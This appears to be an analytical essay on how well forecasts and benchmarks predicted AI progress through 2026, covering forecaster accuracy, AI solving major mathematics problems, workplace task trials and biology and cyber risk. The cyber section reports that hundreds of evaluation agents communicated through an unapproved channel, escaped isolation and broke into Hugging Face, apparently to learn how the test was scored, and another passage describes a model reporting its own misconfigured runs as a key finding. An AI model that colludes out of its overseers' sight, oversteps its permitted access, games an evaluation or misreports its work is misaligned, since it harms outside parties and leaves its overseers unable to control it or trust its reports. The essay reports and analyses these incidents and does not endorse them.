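The panel has since raised its expectations modestly. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 that of a century and 9 that of a millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute did not isolate the effect of any particular test result, and nine months of other news came between the surveys.

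### Who came closest

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results up to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic about AI progress, while experts were somewhat closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but their errors were smaller. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

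That standard is generous, because an advance promised in six months that arrives in 18 has taken three times as long as promised. Todd also chose the questions and was one of the forecasters, so the ranking is an informed judgement rather than a score.

His own forecasts are useful because he was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet several of his forecasts were still too low. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, while the median expert expected 14%. His forecast for the 80% time horizon, six hours by the end of the year, seemed on track in October. He attributes his earlier errors mainly to often forecasting a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also thinks he misread low scores. On many benchmarks, he argues, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress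 as one from 10% to 20%, so small early gains deserve more attention than they get.

Some forecasters made the opposite error. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027 that includes a rapid rise to superhuman AI in the final year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, scored each measurable prediction by its pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

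A February 2026 estimate put the overall pace of events at about 65% of the scenario's, or about three months behind after roughly nine months. A July 2026 update with more data raised the figure to about 75%, or close to four months behind after 15 months.

The individual measures varied widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with 13 in the scenario.

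- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace or only 0.66 times, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, and the higher figure uses a corrected version.

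The 65% also depends on how the scores are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo group similar predictions before averaging. They report that without grouping, the mean would be 75% and the median 84%, but they consider the ungrouped figures a worse measure. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research fell behind pace mainly because they lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

*AI 2027* presents one course of events without probabilities, so we can't calculate a surprisal for it. Todd notes that it was meant as the most likely single path, which was earlier than its authors' median. Still, events were only three or four months behind the scenario after about a year, a small error compared with the panel's on LiveCodeBench Pro. Forecasters who expected events to follow *AI 2027* would have been too early on most measures of ability, but much less surprised by 2026 than those who agreed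 with the median expert.

### Did fresh scores make the 2025 forecasts better?

The AI Digest survey was far more accurate than the 2021 contest or the 2022 tournament. Supporters of evaluations could reasonably credit the richer set of recent scores available to its respondents. But the respondents were also forecasting only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting two or three years ahead, and most of the survey's respondents already expected rapid progress.

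The best evidence on how fresh scores affect forecasts comes from the survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and roughly 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Both groups answered the same question with almost the same time to go, so the new score probably caused most of the change.

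The score helped mainly by giving respondents a higher starting point. A forecast of no change would have been 39 points too low before the announcement and 17 points too low after it, an improvement of 22 points. The respondents improved by about 20 points. They adjusted to the jump, somewhat too strongly, but were no better at predicting further progress. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right partly because it combines early answers that were much too low with later ones that were too high.

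Forecasting only a year ahead does not guarantee accuracy. The Hypermind entrants of 2021 also looked about a year ahead and missed badly, as did the expert panel on LiveCodeBench Pro. Cotra's forecast of the 50% time horizon, also made less than a year ahead, looked too low within seven weeks. Prieto compared Metaculus questions of less than a year with those of about two years and found no relationship between accuracy and how far ahead the forecasts looked. Differences in how far ahead forecasters looked therefore can't fully explain why some were more accurate than others. Accuracy may still fall over longer periods, which these cases can't rule out because few of the questions looked as far ahead as the Olympiad forecast did.

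The respondents' outlook is harder to rule out as an explanation. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. The expert panel had equally recent scores for many of its questions and often forecast no further ahead, yet its median forecasts were far too low. We would expect this if the two groups' forecasts differed mainly because of who made them.

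Within the AI Digest survey, however, expecting faster progress did not improve scores. People who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts on average and scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference in scores was well within chance. Cotra, who came third out of the 421, later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. Everyone in these comparisons expected fast progress by most standards, so the results don't show how a more sceptical group would have done on the same questions.

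Another, simpler explanation is that 2025 was an easy year to forecast. The gains from reasoning models were visible by the time the survey closed, and progress then mostly continued at the new pace, with no similar jump until 2026. Anyone who extended the recent trend from current scores would have done fairly well, as Pimpale and colleagues did with a fitted curve. The one large jump during the survey period, o3's score on FrontierMath, surprised the people who had already answered.

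## Researcher surveys and the mathematics results of 2026

Most AI researchers never enter a forecasting tournament, so their expectations are known mainly from surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran large surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In the last one, it asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and the answers were almost three decades too late.

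### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method, using the 2023 survey as an example. The team looked for contact details for every author from six leading venues (five conferences and one journal) and wrote to around 20,000 people. The first two surveys used only two conferences. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders. In all, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted.

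A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but it could bias the results. AI Impacts compared respondents with people who had not replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents. A more representative sample would therefore probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey, much less than the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists spent on each of their surveys. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that it can cover more topics. A typical answer is therefore a quick judgement by someone who knows the field but may never have thought about that milestone before.

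The wording varies at random too. Some respondents say how likely a milestone is within given numbers of years. Others say how many years it will take for the chance to reach given probabilities, such as 50%. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, giving the probability that respondent $i$ assigns to the milestone by year $t$, and averages the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

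The headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. If one respondent gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 20%, the average for 2040 is 55%, so the headline date falls a little before 2040, even if neither respondent named a year near 2040. Tom Adamczewski's *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* revises this analysis and comes with open code, so others can check how much a date depends on choices in the analysis.

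The choice of question can affect a forecast more than anything that happens between surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2023 the headline date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view of the future.

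### How the dates moved

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost the same questions as earlier surveys, so we can compare answers over time. The forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in *2022 AI expert survey results*, a preliminary report whose final figure was 2060. Using the preliminary figure, the expected wait fell by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys.

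The date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. The date for full automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier, and respondents expected 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones sooner than before, according to a passage from the survey quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those 14 months. The big revision therefore came after a visible advance, though the surveys can't show which products or test results changed people's minds. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the December 2024 survey, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

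Few milestones are easy to grade, partly because AI Impacts asks when something will be feasible, not when somebody will do it. In 2023, respondents gave two milestones each at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028: AI building a payment-processing website, and AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model on its own. Both were probably feasible by 2026, given the length of the software tasks that models can now complete, so these forecasts look about right or slightly too cautious. Respondents expected the mathematics milestone much later.

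### Forecasts for a Millennium problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the end of 2025. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of similar stature in about 2054.

The expert panel answered a similar but easier question in mid-2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less.

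AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. These forecasts did not include a probability for a date that early, but we can estimate one by assuming each forecaster thought the chance was the same every year.

| Forecast | Made in | Implied chance by September 2026 | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median: 50% by 2054 | December 2024 | 4% | 4.6 |
| Panel's lowest quarter: 30% or less by 2040 | Mid-2025 | 3% or less | 5.2 or more |
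| Panel median: 60% by 2040 | Mid-2025 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Panel's highest quarter: 81% or more by 2040 | Mid-2025 | 12% or more | 3.1 or less |

Anyone who expected AI to improve gradually would have put less of the probability in the first two years than this assumption does. Even under this assumption, the most optimistic quarter of the panel had good reason to be surprised.

Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which is 3.8 bits of surprise without any assumption about the years in between. He recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted this kind of progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but we would need to see his other forecasts to tell how much he knew.

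Later, in January 2026, Cotra gave a roughly 20% chance that within the year AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad.

The Olympiad forecast came true in July, when several systems got perfect scores. Cotra reviewed the other forecast in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that August. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but some readers doubted the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper. She called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". If we count it as a yes, her surprisal was 2.3 bits.

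Her other forecasts suggest that mathematics was unusual. AI was slightly better than she expected at playing and designing games, about as good as she expected at making videos and organizing events, and far from able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

### What AI solved

In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) count 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. They consider at least three worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

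On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. It was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best overall measure. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. A forecaster extending the historical rate would have expected fewer than one in six months.

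Mathematicians were surprised too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the days after OpenAI's October release. Tim Santens wrote that one result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed "complete science fiction". People chose to send in these reactions, so we can't infer from them what the average mathematician had expected, but nobody in the field had a comparable event to learn from.

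Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that clear signs would appear before AI became dangerous, and that AI solving Millennium problems would be one of them. He complains that when such a sign arrives, people tend to say they never doubted AI would do it, and name a new sign.

### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

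FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems from many branches of mathematics, was the benchmark most likely to have shown that these results were coming. AI Digest says the problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without working it out.

| Date | Best score | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | Survey respondents' median for the end of 2025 was below 24% |
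| December 2024 | 24% (o3) | After this score, respondents' median for the end of 2025 rose to about 50% |
| August 2025 | Not yet at 41% | Todd, as a panelist, expected 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 |
| End of 2025 | 41% | |
| September 2026 | 94% | |

80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* rounds o3's score to 25% and cites o3 as evidence against claims that AI progress had stalled. The panel remained cautious even after seeing o3's score. In mid-2025, only 23% of its experts and 6% of the public expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most panelists, but the best FrontierMath score passed his end-of-2026 forecast a year early and came close to his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

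At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have predicted the September 2026 score by fitting an S-shaped curve through the latest score, 41%, and an earlier one. The prediction would have depended heavily on which earlier score they chose. A curve starting from o3's 24% a year earlier predicts 55%, which would put the actual score 39 months ahead of trend. A curve starting from the 2% of November 2024 predicts 89%, which would put the actual score only about two and a half months ahead.

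The second curve looks much better, but a forecaster had little reason to prefer it, because almost all of its steepness comes from o3, whose gain could easily have been a one-off. Someone who took both curves seriously would have expected scores to pass 90% between October 2026 and the spring of 2029, a wide range but considerably earlier than most of the panel expected.

### The case for doubting that the skill would carry over

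Todd says his forecast was low because he did not expect FrontierMath to saturate so quickly and because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having genuinely new ideas. The second doubt was common. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says that the Olympiad gold medals of 2025 shocked mathematicians but did not necessarily mean that AI would make important advances in research.

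There were good reasons for this doubt. Whoever writes a test problem knows that it has a solution and that a person can find it in reasonable time. Experts have failed to solve famous open problems for decades, so the methods they know probably aren't enough, and there may be no proof of manageable length. FrontierMath's problems take experts days at most. Extrapolating from those to problems that people have spent whole careers on is a much larger step than extrapolating from 41% to 94% on the same test.

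Problems set in advance also suit the way developers train reasoning models, because a program can check the final answer. Research involves choosing which intermediate results to aim for, and there is no answer key to check those choices against.

The evidence from real open problems was mixed for most of 2026. One early source was Thomas Bloom's online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although in some cases someone had only found or verified an old solution. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped to solve around 50 of the Erdős problems by late March 2026, some with almost no human involvement. But many problems on the list are obscure, and a problem can stay open for years because few people have tried it.

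Epoch AI added a set of open problems to FrontierMath in February 2026. Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had produced solutions to one of them. By August AI had solved three of 50. A comment in the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that these were mostly the less interesting ones, and reported that OpenAI had tried its newest model on the Millennium problems without success.

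Some people who followed the subject closely expected this unevenness to last. In early 2026, Epoch AI published an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but was hard to benchmark. A sceptic could therefore cite direct evidence for their view just weeks before the Navier–Stokes result.

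Other evidence pointed the opposite way. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to First Proof, a set of ten difficult problems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that answers to seven of them got a passing grade across four systems. Then in August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had made progress on ten major open problems. The computing needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

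### Where the doubters were right

The sceptics wrongly concluded that AI would not solve famous problems, but they were right that skill at set problems carried over only partly to open ones. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release. It published results on 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%, at a time when the best FrontierMath score was 94%.

A model that solves only 6% of the problems it tries can still solve many if it attempts thousands. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole effort cost at most a few million dollars. Human mathematicians can work on only a handful of problems in a career, so a 6% chance of success would put most of them off. Many sceptics seem to have asked whether AI could reliably solve open problems, although it didn't need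 to be reliable to solve many of them.

The results don't support another fallback argument, that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, and a computer might find one by searching. Only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

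Whether the proofs contain new ideas is harder to settle. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had several times used a technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart used the same technique. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" even though the technique was already known, and added that mathematicians themselves are said to have just a few tricks that they apply again and again. If so, solving famous problems may require less novelty than the doubters assumed.

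### How much warning FrontierMath gave

The warning time depends on which result a reader should have treated as the warning.

| Public sign | Date | Months before Navier–Stokes | Months before Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath reaches 24% | December 2024 | 21 | 23 |
| FrontierMath reaches 41% | End of 2025 | 9 | 11 |
| Models solve one of FrontierMath's open problems | By late March 2026 | 6 | 8 |
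| First Proof grades | June 2026 | 3 | 5 |
| Astra's ten problems | August 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| FrontierMath reaches 94% | By September 2026 | 0 | 2 |

Six months is the fairest estimate of the warning this benchmark gave, because the open problem that models solved by March was its first direct test of whether their skill carried over to unsolved problems. That result was a warning about open problems in general, not about the most famous ones. Counting from the 24% score would give almost two years, but choosing that score now would be hindsight, because nobody had said in advance which score would mean that famous problems were within reach. Saturation would have been the natural threshold, and it gave almost no warning. These lead times are measured to the public announcements, and the companies' own researchers knew of the results earlier.

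A better forecast of the benchmark would have removed only part of the surprise. If someone at the start of 2026 gave FrontierMath a 20% chance of saturating that year, and a Millennium problem a 20% chance of being solved if it did, then, ignoring other routes, they gave the solution a 4% chance, which amounts to 4.6 bits of surprise. Knowing for certain that the benchmark would saturate would have raised that chance to 20% and halved the surprise. The remaining 2.3 bits came from not knowing what a high score would mean.

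At the end of 2025, a careful reader of the scores could have predicted that FrontierMath would saturate within about three years and that AI would solve some minor open problems in 2026. Giving AI even a 10% or 15% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year would have been bold. Cotra had seen the same scores and gave only a 20% chance to a publishable paper, a much lower bar.

By August, two months before OpenAI's October release, the reader could have made a better forecast from public figures. Three solutions to 50 open problems is a rate of 6%, and applying it to 4,000 problems gives 240. The release had about 234 full solutions. The match is partly luck, since the two sets of problems differed and three successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%, but even the low end implies dozens of solved problems. The calculation could not have been used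 to predict that the Riemann hypothesis would be next. The clearest public hint of that was the weaker form of the hypothesis in the October release, about six weeks before the full proof.

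## What systems in use confirmed or contradicted

Mathematicians can check a proof about as strictly as a grader checks a test answer, so it was fairly clear when AI had solved an open problem. Most other work has no such check, so we have to rely on company records, trials with human participants, and incidents to find out whether test scores predicted what AI would do in use. These sources can reveal false alarms as well as misses.

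### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI at work, covering research tasks that its own staff give to agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

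OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), described how the company made such estimates. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Task lengths were estimates, whereas METR pays people to do many of its tasks and times them.

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over the year, which could explain part of the improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. If 40% of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing this code, agents would succeed 47% of the time. If the share of monitoring rose to 60%, they would succeed 57% of the time without improving at either task.

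We can make a rough comparison with the benchmark trend by fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks. For the fit, we treat every task in a group as having that group's middle length on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
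| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If they are about right, the benchmark trend predicted fairly well how fast agents would become able to do longer research tasks about half the time, but not how fast they would become reliable.

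In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system usually succeeds.

### How Naam calculated the gap

Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that the horizons implied by benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The internal horizons come from OpenAI's November report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

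The benchmark horizons in these ratios are estimated from a model's ECI score, using the past relationship between ECI scores and METR time horizons. The result depends heavily on which model is chosen. The ratios of 33 and 41 are based on models matched to those behind the companies' figures. Using the frontier on 1 September instead gives a horizon of 26.7 hours and ratios of 133 and 177.

Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives Naam's internal horizons as about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so the internal horizons look reasonable. The 26.7-hour benchmark figure is much less reliable, because it is almost nine times the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos Preview in May. Dividing METR's figure by 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 16, although this compares one company's model with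 another company's work.

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. If the first comparison also used 12 minutes for OpenAI, the benchmark horizon in that comparison was about 6.6 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the benchmark horizon at 50% would be about 36 hours. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is a little over two hours, so the gap would again be about 16-fold.

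A 33-fold gap in time is also not a 33-fold gap in difficulty. Fithian found that METR's tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30, and both internal horizons fall in that range. If the same is true of company work, a small improvement could raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be roughly twice as long.

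These corrections narrow the gap, but it is still large. The main reply is that the two horizons are measured on different kinds of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and a program can grade them, while a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier work or have no clear goal. Naam agrees that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, but he thinks people should therefore not use benchmarks to forecast what AI will do in real jobs.

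Whether the trend was a false alarm depends on how people interpreted it. METR's 2025 paper says that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear", but according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. The trend would have been about right or too cautious as a forecast of METR's own measurements, but far too optimistic as a forecast of how long a task a company could safely leave to an agent.

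Naam also considers that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The increase is a sign of rapid change, but we can't convert the estimate into a time horizon or compare it with OpenAI's unaided success rate. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

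### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by testing models on its own staff's work and grading the results by hand. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

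The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This score may overstate how close they were to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to notice that mistake before the rest of the work was useful.

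Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor at analyzing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on the ECI. A buyer or forecaster who looked only at the ECI would have had no reason to expect that 17-point difference.

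The two rounds also suggest that progress on this work is uneven. If the tasks and grading were comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's did not change. The average may understate progress, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step.

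In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) suggest why a total score can be a poor guide. We learn little from a high jumper's 85% success rate unless we know how high the bar was. They therefore label test questions by how much they demand of 18 abilities, such as memory and planning, and estimate the level of demand each AI system can handle for each ability. They also asked 410 employees which abilities their work required.

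The six profiled systems varied more across abilities than across model families. This fits Epoch AI's finding that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. But the method only ranks how well a system suits different tasks. It doesn't test whether the system is good enough at any of them, so an employer would still need a trial.

### Virology scores and novices in a laboratory

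In biology, experts were too cautious in predicting test scores and too confident about what the scores would mean in practice. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Testers measured that result in 2025, years earlier than the experts had estimated. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within five years, and thinks it equally likely to happen in any year until it does, gives it a 13% chance in the first year. If it happens that year, the surprise is 2.9 bits.

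The same experts expected the risk of a human-caused epidemic to rise sharply if AI gained several abilities, including this one. AI companies also took such results seriously. Several added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

Active Site's trial with 153 novices, which appeared in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. About four novices with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with about five with only the internet.

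The trial is strong evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected. If the true success rate for novices with language models were 27%, as the median forecaster predicted, four or fewer successes would have been almost impossible. But the trial could easily have missed a small effect. If the true rate were 10%, about one in nine such trials would produce four or fewer successes.

The companies had not predicted that the ability would arrive by any date, so their safeguards were not a response to a false alarm. The forecasters did make a prediction that could be scored, and it was much too high, most likely because the written tests were weak evidence about laboratory work. A model can correctly answer a written question about how to fix a failed experiment, but a novice may not notice what went wrong, describe it accurately or carry out the advice.

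The scores could still prove to be an early warning. The trial used models that were already well behind the best by the time its results appeared, and better models may help novices more. A similar trial would have to find a clear benefit from newer models to confirm the warning. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, which uses 100 tasks to test how well agents interpret raw experimental data and handle everyday laboratory science. This is closer to practical work than an exam, but it tests the agent rather than a novice following its advice.

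The result also suggests that some earlier forecasts about biology may have been less wrong than they seemed. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave OpenAI's biology rating a 30% chance of rising to "high", and were surprised when it did. They may have correctly doubted that models could give novices much practical help, and misjudged only how OpenAI would treat the uncertainty.

### Cyber attacks outside the test

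Epoch AI data linked in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, indicate that the number of cyber incidents has been flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but not against the test results behind warnings about models' cyber attack skill. Companies restricted access to some models, defenders repaired flaws, and attackers may need time to change their methods. Victims may also not have discovered or reported some attacks.

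Restricting access to a model mostly delays the spread of similar capabilities. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. Flat incident counts in the first few months are therefore weak evidence of what will happen once similar models are widely available.

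One serious incident came from the testing itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

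Earlier tests had measured much of the skill involved. By May, GPT-5.5 could sometimes take over AISI's simulated company network. That network was undefended, but the result was still good reason not to rely on a weak barrier between such a model and the internet.

There had also been signs that models might misuse these skills, such as the reckless behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic. The published cyber tests did not measure how a large group of agents would behave if they found a way to work together. Someone who had read all this could have foreseen an agent leaving its test environment, but probably not hundreds of agents organizing an attack.

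OpenAI's formal warning seems to have come late. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments. It did not find preliminary evidence until 7 August that its upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. If the agents in the break-in had similar abilities, OpenAI learned of the danger from the incident before its evaluation detected it.

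California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". In its September report, the company says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring.

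California's claim depends roughly on whether a careful developer should have guarded against attacks of this kind, even if nobody predicted this one. A 2% chance of a break-in would justify any precaution that prevents it and costs less than a fiftieth of the damage expected from a break-in. By that standard, the public test results from April and May were probably enough to justify strong isolation. The case may also depend on how well OpenAI had isolated its agents and what its staff knew, which those results don't show.

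OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new evaluation, modelled on the July break-in, that tests whether the model respects limits on its behaviour. This evaluation may catch a repeat of the incident, but OpenAI could design it only after the incident had happened. The announcement also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview had produced full exploits for only about half of the flaws, so ExploitBench can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous.

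### Old models in academic papers

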